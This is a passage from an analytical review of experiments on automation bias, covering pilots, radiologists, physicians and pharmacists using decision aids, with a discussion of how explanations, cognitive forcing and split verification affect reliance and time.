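Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from what the psychologist Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and they stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The researchers were surprised that people whose software caught only 56% of malfunctions were no more watchful than people whose software caught 87.5%. But the experiment had only 24 people spread over four conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

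These results don't justify making an aid's reliability vary. The software with varying reliability handled 72% of malfunctions on average, so if people caught 80% of the rest, 5.6% of all malfunctions went unhandled. With software that consistently handles 87.5%, a person needs to catch only 55% of the rest to match that result, and the software leaves them two malfunctions every ten minutes instead of four or five.

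When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They were able to check, but did it less well when other tasks competed for their attention. The researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, and set no penalty for missing a malfunction. The experiment therefore shows that attention shifted and that this affected detection, but it can't establish that people monitored less than they should have. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, so the group that missed more failures showed no visible gain there.

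In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over steering, fuel or monitoring for ten minutes at a time, and people generally did better on their remaining tasks. The benefit shrank with practice, so a trial that uses beginners may overstate how much an aid helps experienced people.

### Missed prompts and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a flight task with an aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red.

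Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
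|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 (implied by the total) | 2.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for people without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

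In the 1999 paper, people with an imperfect aid got five more of the 100 events right than unaided participants did. The abstract states that unaided participants did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the disparity stated in the abstract as cause for alarm about cockpit design.

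The aid increased correct responses by 11.2 on ordinary events and reduced them by 6.2 on events where it failed, for a net gain of five. If an error on an event where the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the aid does more harm than good. The aid failed on 12% of events in the experiment. If people had behaved the same way at other failure rates, it would have stopped improving the total number of correct responses once it failed on about 20% of events.

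The aid saved no measurable effort. The two groups rated the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard, and people with the aid tracked the target no better than people without it. The aid improved only accuracy. Every trial had a fixed length, so the experiment could not have detected a time saving.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. They thought it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors (the correlations were 0.44 with omissions and 0.66 with commissions). However, they answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been rationalising their behaviour.

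### Training, a second person and accountability

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems to stand in for other cockpit duties. Some participants were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A third group also received a short lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

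The second person, the order to verify and the prompt on the screen made no significant difference to either kind of error. The lesson reduced commission errors. People who had it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on omissions, perhaps because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people no cue to check.

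These remedies take very different amounts of time. A lesson takes minutes and applies to every later task, so cutting one type of error by a third is worthwhile, even though people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A second crew member doubles the hours spent on the shared task, and the gain expected from two independent checkers did not appear here. Skitka cites *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard when others share the job, as one reason to expect a weak result.

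Professional pilots made these errors too. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots experienced with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers analysed the data afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable, regardless of their assigned group, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable, and it gives employers little guidance on how to make pilots feel that way.

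The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had never appeared, so asking people whether they checked may be an unreliable way to measure verification.

Not all participants over-relied on automation. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes experiments by Riley in which students could choose whether to let software sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the share did not fall after the software failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure. In both groups, many people did not change their habit when the aid's performance changed.

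### The attentional account

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains these results together in terms of attention. A person has several tasks and can attend closely to only some of them. Manual tasks need constant input, and neglecting them has visible effects at once, as when a target drifts off centre. The automated task usually looks fine whether or not anybody checks it. People therefore shift their attention to the manual tasks, and because the aid is usually right, those who skip a check seldom see any harm from it.

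On this account, practice alone does not help because people working with a mostly reliable aid learn that skipping a check usually has no consequences. The review extends the explanation to automation bias. A person may look at both the aid's advice and a gauge that contradicts it without taking in what the gauge shows. How much this happens depends on the person and the situation as well as the aid. For example, Gawron describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring and tracking.

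The most direct support for the account is that Parasuraman and colleagues found good detection when monitoring was the only task. Aviation incidents are consistent with it too. Gawron also reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from a US reporting system, covering 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and its most common cause was distraction by another task.

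The review claims that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's lesson reduced commission errors, so the claim is better supported if it means that they do not eliminate the bias than if it means that they have no effect. To explain why some bias remains, Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that several mechanisms can make a person look over-reliant and that training addresses only some of them. For example, a radiologist who misses an unmarked tumour may have trusted the software, run out of time, or looked carefully and judged the spot harmless. A warning about trust would help only in the first case.

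Attention may also explain why some laboratory experiments find over-reliance and others find under-reliance. Douer and Meyer's students, who gave a warning light too little weight, had the rectangle in front of them and had already formed an impression of it when they decided. Skitka's students had to look away from the target to check a gauge. People seem more likely to discount an aid when their own evidence is already in view, and more likely to follow it when getting that evidence takes a separate step. This remains a conjecture because no experiment described here varied only this feature.

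### When the check itself is hard

A person can check a gauge at a glance, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to gather findings from several places, hold them in mind and compare them with other possible explanations. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from human factors and health care, taking into account how hard it was to verify the automation's output. They found automation bias in people who had only one task, which the prevailing view in human factors did not predict. These tasks typically involved diagnosis and were hard to verify.

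Lyell and Coiera conclude that over-reliance depends on *cognitive load*, the demand that a task places on working memory, whether the load comes from doing several tasks at once or from one difficult check. Their explanation still centres on attention, but it implies a different remedy. Taking other duties away from a doctor will not be enough if the check alone fills the doctor's working memory.

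Studies report automation bias in very different ways, and Lyell and Coiera found that few tested it statistically against a control group. Without a control group, a researcher cannot tell which errors the aid caused and which people would have made anyway. In Skitka's experiment, the control group missed almost none of the unannounced events, so nearly all of the aided group's misses could be attributed to the aid. That attribution is harder to make in a difficult diagnostic task, where people miss a lot even without an aid.

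A harder check can also cancel the time an aid saves. In the earlier example of the ten-minute task, doubling the check from four minutes to eight raises the average time with the aid from 6.5 minutes to 10.5, which is slower than working by hand. If the extra load also means that people catch only half the errors, the average is ten minutes, the same as by hand, and accuracy is 89.5% instead of 95%. The aid is then useful only to people who can safely use it without checking. People who skip a hard check may be responding sensibly to its difficulty, which is a reason to try making the check easier before blaming them.

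### When a better aid leads to less effort

In the flight experiments, other work drew people's attention away, but people can also decide to do less. Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed job applications using AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI.

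This is effort crowd-out, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also found in their fact-checking experiment. Here it accompanied worse decisions. A manager who looked only at hours would have preferred the better AI because it saved more time. The finding also matches the prediction by Huang and colleagues that a better AI can lower some workers' accuracy. But a more accurate aid should still produce more accurate results in most circumstances, and a single experiment cannot show how often a better AI leads to worse decisions.

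### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an aid so that people have to think before they can take its advice. For example, they may have to commit to their own answer before seeing the aid's, or wait for the advice to appear. Buçinca and colleagues published the main experiment on this in 2021. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites it as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more than explanations alone do. But participants in the experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

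Those ratings make sense given the effort involved. A person who has to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's output does the whole original task and then reads the output as well. In the ten-minute example, that takes at least 11 minutes, plus any time spent on disagreements. This kind of cognitive forcing therefore cannot save time on the task. It suits aids meant to prevent errors, such as one that provides a second reading of a scan, but not aids meant to save time. Making people wait for the output could still save time, but the delay counts towards total effort if they can do nothing else in the meantime.

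### Explanations and verifiability

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explaining an AI system's advice may make the system more acceptable to users but often fails to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Greater effort on verification reduced complacency towards wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves. Their review excluded conference papers and preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears.

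Si and colleagues (2024) tested language-model explanations as a fact-checking aid with 80 online workers. People who read the model's explanation of why a claim was true or false worked faster than people who read search results, and were about as accurate. But when the explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it. Both the time saving and the over-reliance probably arose because readers could reach a verdict without going through the evidence. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced over-reliance but gave people more to read, and people who read both arguments did not significantly outperform those who used search results.

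Fok and Weld (2024) give a general account of such results, arguing that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it makes the aid's recommendation easier to verify. In their view, it does not matter whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues note that an explanation may not describe the real process, because a model's account of its own reasoning can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

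Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference timetable shows what easier verification means. If an aid reports a conflict and names two talks in the same room at the same hour, the organiser can confirm it by looking at two entries. If the aid reports that there are no conflicts, no pair of entries can confirm that, and a fluent description of how carefully the aid checked does not help. The same aid can thus be easy to verify when it reports a problem and hard to verify when it reports none. The asymmetry between flagged and unflagged cases therefore applies to the effort of each check as well as the number of checks.

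The thesis is persuasive as an account of why explanations disappoint, but the claim that they help only when they let people verify an answer may be too strong. An explanation could in principle help people judge which kinds of case an aid handles badly, without helping them verify any particular answer. Even a verifiable explanation helps only if people use it. Skitka's students had a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

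### Splitting a check into smaller ones

When no single check is easy, the person can ask for the argument in pieces and test some of them. Zhang and colleagues work out when these tests justify accepting a claim. Under their rule, the person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If each check has a known chance of exposing an error, the chance of accepting a false claim has a known upper limit.

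Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) by hand is slow and error-prone, but Freivalds' test can check a proposed answer with a much shorter calculation that uses randomly chosen numbers. Each round of the standard test accepts a wrong answer at most half the time, so five rounds accept one at most 1 time in 32. Using assumed figures for mental load, Zhang and colleagues show that five such checks can meet a reliability target that one direct multiplication with the same total effort cannot.

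Splitting verification into five checks can cause correct answers to be rejected, because an answer must pass all five. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and any slip makes the check fail, about 23% of correct answers are sent back for needless rework. Splitting also helps little when there is an error in only one place. To have a 95% chance of finding a single conflict among 20 timetable requirements by checking them at random, the organiser needs to check 19.

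The experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite had mixed results on how well people handle small checks. In Saunders and colleagues (2020), judges who each saw one step of an argument could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Saunders and colleagues (2022) later found that criticisms written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In other experiments, judges who questioned a single model, which defended the wrong answer half the time, were less accurate than judges who heard two models argue opposite sides. However, a debate gives the judge two arguments to follow, so the time judges spend needs to be compared along with their accuracy.

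Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult test questions. Answers that were not revised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a tired or hurried person would carry out the checks.

### Are people and AI better together?

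*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two improved on the better one's performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it when the AI outperformed people.

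This result compares the pair with the better of the two partners, so it doesn't show that aids make people worse. An aid can raise a person's accuracy a good deal and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone. *Automation bias*, an older review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), compared aided with unaided decisions, mainly in health care. It noted that most research found better overall performance with an aid, though researchers often overlooked the new errors the aid introduced. The two results are compatible, and Meyer and Kuchar's model leads one to expect both.

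The experiments in the 2024 analysis predate current AI systems, so its averages should not be treated as a forecast for them. If AI now outperforms people at more decision tasks, the pattern in the analysis implies that human involvement lowers accuracy in more cases. The later review by Romeo and Conti suggests that adding explanations alone is unlikely to fix this. Neither result establishes whether combining people and AI saves work, and a pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone may still be the best arrangement when a person must be accountable for the decision.

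### From the laboratory to a working day

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than those of many aids in use, because an experiment with one failure a month would take years. Parasuraman and colleagues programmed a malfunction every 38 seconds on average, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. When failures are rarer, each one is harder to catch, but they do less harm in total.

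Skitka's figures give a rough limit on the trade-off. If the aid failed on one event in 100 and people always missed the failure, they would still gain about 12.6 correct responses on the other 99 events and lose about one. The missed failure would have to be about 13 times as harmful as an ordinary error to cancel the gain. It could well be that harmful in aviation or medicine, so a low failure rate does not make checking unnecessary.

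A student who misses a gauge in a simulator suffers no consequences. Real danger might make people more careful, though Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not. The sessions were also short. Skitka's students flew for about 67 minutes, and participants in the complacency experiments for two hours. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people took a task back after ten minutes of automation, but this does not show whether operators lose skills over months, as Bainbridge expected.

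The students' lack of training may be the most serious limitation, because it affects the aid's benefit as well as the errors. Skitka's students responded correctly to 82% of the ordinary events without the aid and 94% with it. Professionals who could already reach 94% unaided would gain nothing on those events. They would still be exposed to the aid's failures, so they would perform worse overall with the aid unless their expertise also made them better at noticing when it was wrong.

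## Experiments with clinicians using diagnostic aids

Experiments with working clinicians show how trained professionals use an aid, and some of them also record time.

### A large experiment with radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The aid was CheXpert, an image-reading system published in 2019 that gives a probability for each of several conditions. CheXpert is old by current standards, but the experiment is mainly about how people use such output. The figures below come from the August 2026 revision of the study, which was first issued in July 2023.

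A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so the history gave the radiologist information that the AI didn't have. For each condition, the radiologist gave the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (areas of lung filled with something other than air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

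The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling true cases from non-cases. But when radiologists saw its predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's and no closer to the specialists' pooled opinion, which served as the correct answer. Without help, their stated probabilities differed from the pooled opinion by 0.226 on average. With the AI, the difference was 0.003 larger, which is within the margin of error, and that margin is narrow enough to rule out an average improvement of more than about 2%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the difference by 4%.

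The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses offset each other. The aid improved performance when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

Radiologists also took longer with the aid. They spent about 154 seconds per case with the X-ray alone and six seconds (4%) more with the AI's predictions, with a margin of error from about one to eleven extra seconds. They still had to examine the image and enter every answer themselves, so the predictions mostly added to what they had to read.

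Ignorance of the aid's quality does not explain these results. The researchers told participants how well the aid had performed in earlier tests and showed them 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Offering a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Two errors in using the aid's evidence

To explain why a good aid did not help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using the odds rule from signal detection theory. They took logarithms, so that multiplying the odds becomes adding, and put a weight on each term:

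*log odds with the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds without the AI*

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and use a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they already know. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight (*d*) of 0.88. This underweighting of the AI, called automation neglect, means that a prediction that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only about 1.8.

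Automation neglect alone could not have made the decisions worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. The proof assumes that *d* is exactly 1, which is near the estimate. Some other error must explain the cases where the aid did harm.

Agarwal and colleagues call the other error *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. In the earlier example of the bright patch, the flag adds nothing once the radiologist has seen the patch, so the probability of disease should stay at 10%. A radiologist who still multiplies the odds by 1.8 arrives at 16%. This radiologist gives the aid too much weight here, despite giving it too little in general.

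This error can make people adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that the AI would normally score at 80%, but this time the AI gives 30%. The low score is a reason to be less suspicious. But only about 15% of cases have the condition, so a radiologist who treats the score as fresh evidence will become more suspicious because 30% is above average. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

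The model's predictions also match the gains and losses. In the 25% of assessments where the model predicted that the aid would help, the distance from the standard fell by 0.095. In the 22% where it predicted an update in the wrong direction, the distance rose by 0.042. In the rest, where the model allows either result, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel, which explains why the aid produced no average change even though it often improved or worsened assessments.

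The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Radiologists may use the probability scale differently, so the researchers repeated the analysis after adjusting each person's stated probabilities to match how often the condition was present. After this adjustment, the weights were 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own opinion, which leaves very little automation neglect in the relative sense. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

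The evidence that the AI outperforms radiologists is also weaker than the evidence that the aid did not help them. When the researchers used the pooled opinion of the other participants as the correct answer, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and the aid made answers slightly worse on average.

### Choosing between the radiologist, the AI and both

If radiologists use predictions badly, it may be better not to show them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. The options were the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. The best option is the one with the lowest total cost:

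*total cost = cost of a missed case × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time*

Expected errors are measured in missed cases, with a false alarm counted as half a missed case, the median value implied by the radiologists' own recommendations. The AI's prediction is counted as free, and a radiologist costs $10 per case with or without it, because the times were so similar. The results hardly changed when the researchers instead charged for the actual time at $3.60 a minute, which makes the extra six seconds cost 36 cents.

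If a missed case costs $1,000, a $10 reading is worthwhile when it prevents more than one missed case per 100 readings. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction adds 36 cents to the cost of a reading, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one more missed case in about 2,800 readings. The extra time is therefore a minor objection to showing radiologists the prediction, and the main objection is accuracy. Where the AI was confident that a condition was absent, aided radiologists did better than unaided ones, but the AI alone did better still and took no human time. Where the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

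For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if missing an opacity costs less than $100. If missing one is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division of work that minimizes errors costs about 49% less than having a radiologist read every case, and it also produces fewer errors. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their other evidence, many more of them should see it.

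The calculation treats one condition at a time, so it probably overstates the saving. If a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for fractures, letting the AI decide alone whether it shows opacity saves little time. The calculation also leaves out the work of monitoring the AI's unaided decisions. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they are sent only those that were difficult for the AI.

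### What wrong suggestions do

Other researchers have planted mistakes in the advice rather than relying on those of a real model such as CheXpert. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment is summarized in *Augmentation or erosion*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

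When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they combine the harm from one with the help from the other. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) also measured unaided accuracy in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 images of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students, who classified each as an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear. The participants then saw the same images with made-up AI probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three images.

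| Images | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (18) | 67% | 83% |
| Aid wrong (3) | 41% | 25% |
| All (21) | 64% | 75% |

With the aid, participants' accuracy was 58 percentage points higher on images where the advice was right than on the three where it was wrong. Without the aid, the gap was 26 points, because those three images were harder. Compared with their own unaided answers, participants gained 16 points where the aid was right and lost 16 where it was wrong. On these figures, the aid increases the number of correct answers if it is right more than half the time.

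The gain may be smaller than this. Hedman and colleagues also published a count of every answer before and after the advice, which implies that overall accuracy with the aid was 70% rather than 75%. If so, the gain on the 18 images was about 11 points, and the aid would have to be right about 60% of the time to break even.

On the three misleading images, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among participants with at least 11 years of experience and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced group's final score was higher only because its initial score was higher. Three images are too few to show whether experience protects against bad advice about eardrums.

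A decision aid can do as much damage by failing to flag something as by flagging the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. These were omission errors, like those Skitka's students made.

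The same review cites an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice, including advice from a confident colleague.

### How the same aid can get too little and too much weight

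Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists were wrong when the aid was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how far radiologists' probabilities moved compared with an ideal reasoner's. Because the measures differ, the apparent findings of too much trust in AI in the first experiment and too little in the second do not necessarily conflict.

An ideal reasoner can do very badly on the first measure. Suppose a clinician choosing between two diagnoses is right 70% of the time, and an aid is independently right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the aid is right in 79% of cases, so a clinician who knows nothing else about the case should follow it. Doing so raises the clinician's overall accuracy from 70% to 90%, but lowers their accuracy on the cases where the aid is wrong from 70% to zero. A large fall in accuracy when the aid is wrong therefore does not prove that people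 gave it too much weight. To prove that, a researcher has to show that they followed the aid more often than its record and their own evidence justified.

In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists probably overestimated the aid's accuracy, because it was right in all of the first ten cases but only 28 of the last 40. They could have discovered the change only by catching the aid's errors. The chest X-ray experiment had no initial period of perfect performance, and the examples shown beforehand included the aid's ordinary output.

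The displays also differed. A reader can copy a suggested BI-RADS category as a finished answer, but has to interpret a probability of 35% for airspace opacity and decide how to combine it with the image. Finished answers probably encourage copying, and probabilities probably encourage readers to rely on their own judgment, but testing this would require showing the same predictions in both forms.

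Participants in Hedman and colleagues' study relied on the aid both too much and too little. When the aid was wrong, they gave up 174 of the 322 answers they had originally got right (54%). When it was right, they kept 746 of their 1,530 wrong answers (49%), though this figure is less certain because the count conflicts with the reported total. On these figures, they changed about half their answers whether the aid was right or wrong. Asking them to trust the aid more would correct some of the wrong answers they kept, but would also lead them to give up more right ones.

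### Stronger and weaker readers

Older studies of mammography software suggest that an aid's effect depends on the reader's skill. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 readers examine 60 cases with computer prompts and 19 other readers examine the same cases without them. Half of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed to mark half of those cancers properly. Readers with the prompts found fewer cancers overall, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark properly.

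Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) then reanalysed a larger data set, in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts, in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on 15 difficult ones.

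The first effect is a gain of about 32 correct decisions in 1,980 readings, and the second is a loss of about 13 in 90. An average over all readers could therefore show a benefit even while the best readers were missing cancers they would otherwise have found. One plausible reason is that strong readers can find subtle cancers that the software misses, but may dismiss them when the software leaves them unmarked. However, the result for strong readers rests on six people, and the researchers separated skilled from less skilled readers, and easy from difficult cancers, after seeing the data.

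The chest X-ray experiment did not show this pattern. About 48% of radiologists improved with the aid, but a later analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. A second analysis found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. That makes sense if the hard part is knowing when to defer to the aid, since even a highly skilled person may not know which of their opinions are doubtful. A hospital that gives an aid only to its junior staff could easily miss the people who would benefit most.

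### Advice from language models

A language model can give a whole diagnosis with reasons, rather than just mark an image. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For one group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice.

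All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet errors in the advice still harmed their performance. The course may have reduced that harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without a language model, so it measures the harm from errors in the advice but cannot show whether the model was useful overall.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues did include unaided physicians. It gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, released in 2023. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As with the chest X-rays, the aid did better than most of the people using it, and access to it produced little or none of the possible gain.

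Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The review proposes another explanation, that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, which fits Lyell and Coiera's argument about hard checks. If so, a more accurate model will not by itself help physicians who have no quick way to tell when it is right. More recent models may give better advice, but a shortage of good advice did not cause the trial's result.

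### What pharmacists look at when the aid is wrong

Checking can take longer when an aid is wrong, and eye-tracking can show what people look at during that time. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists each checked 200 filled prescriptions on a screen. They compared a photograph of the pills in each bottle with a reference picture, then accepted or rejected the bottle. In half the checks, an AI system showed whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. Fifteen of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the system was.

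The pharmacists used the aid but still inspected the photographs themselves. Between 19% and 26% of their eye fixations were on the AI's part of the screen. They spent a median of 0.80 seconds looking at the photograph without the aid, 0.80 seconds with the simple display, and 0.92 seconds with the certainty chart. Looking at the AI's output took additional time.

Pharmacists looked at the photograph for a median of 1.30 seconds when the AI's advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. Tsai and colleagues interpret the shorter time with correct advice as a sign of automation bias. But the pharmacists could equally have noticed a conflict when the advice was wrong and looked again, as a careful checker should. The AI may also have failed on photographs that were hard for anyone to read.

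In the team's separate report on decisions, the simple display slowed pharmacists down, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy. Pharmacists with the certainty chart looked at the photograph for longer, but they made faster decisions, and the chart protected them from approving wrongly filled bottles. Timing a single step may therefore be misleading, because a display can lengthen that step and still shorten the whole task.

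### Estimates of reading time

Many smaller experiments have timed people reading medical images with AI. Chen and colleagues (2024) pooled 36 of them in *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction in medical image interpretation*. When readers saw the AI's output alongside the image, reading time fell by an average of 27% (margin of error 18% to 36%). People had 44% fewer images to read when AI acted as a second reader and 62% fewer when it screened out cases beforehand.

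The last two figures mostly reflect a decision to have people read fewer images, as in the mammography trials where software replaces one of two readers. The 27% figure comes closer to measuring whether an aid makes a given reading faster. A 27% reduction would save about 42 seconds per case on the chest X-rays studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who found an increase of six seconds.

The difference is likely due to the task. An aid can save a good deal of time when reading means searching hundreds of slices of a scan or measuring many spots by hand, and much less when it means giving an opinion on one X-ray. Chen and colleagues warned that the results varied widely and that study quality was uneven. The average is therefore a poor predictor of any particular aid's effect. It also covers only the reading, not any work passed on to others.

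### How the design of an experiment affects its result

Like the flight experiments, experiments with clinicians usually include far more errors by the aid, and far more disease, than people meet in practice. Tsai and colleagues' system was right 98.46% of the time, but they selected cases so that it was right only 79% of the time. Wrong advice and the extra looking that went with it were therefore about 14 times as common as they would have been in practice. An average over all the checks would overstate the burden of bad advice.

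Adding cases with disease to an experiment has the opposite effect on false alarms. The aid in the earlier example of 10,000 cases raised 11 false flags for every true one. If half of the cases had the disease, it would raise nine true flags for every false one. Readers in such an experiment spend little time on false alarms and learn that a flag is usually worth following. Neither would be true in screening. Experiments can correct for this by reporting results separately for right advice, wrong advice, cases with disease and cases without it, and then weighting them by how often each occurs in the clinic.

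When the same person reads a case twice, memory can affect the second answer. A *washout* is a gap between the two readings that gives people time to forget. Hedman and colleagues did not use one, and their participants saw every image again immediately, always with the aid, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

Agarwal and colleagues addressed this problem with three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then with it. All three designs gave similar results for accuracy. In the second design, seeing an AI prediction in an earlier session had no detectable influence on later answers, so two weeks seems to have been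 long enough.

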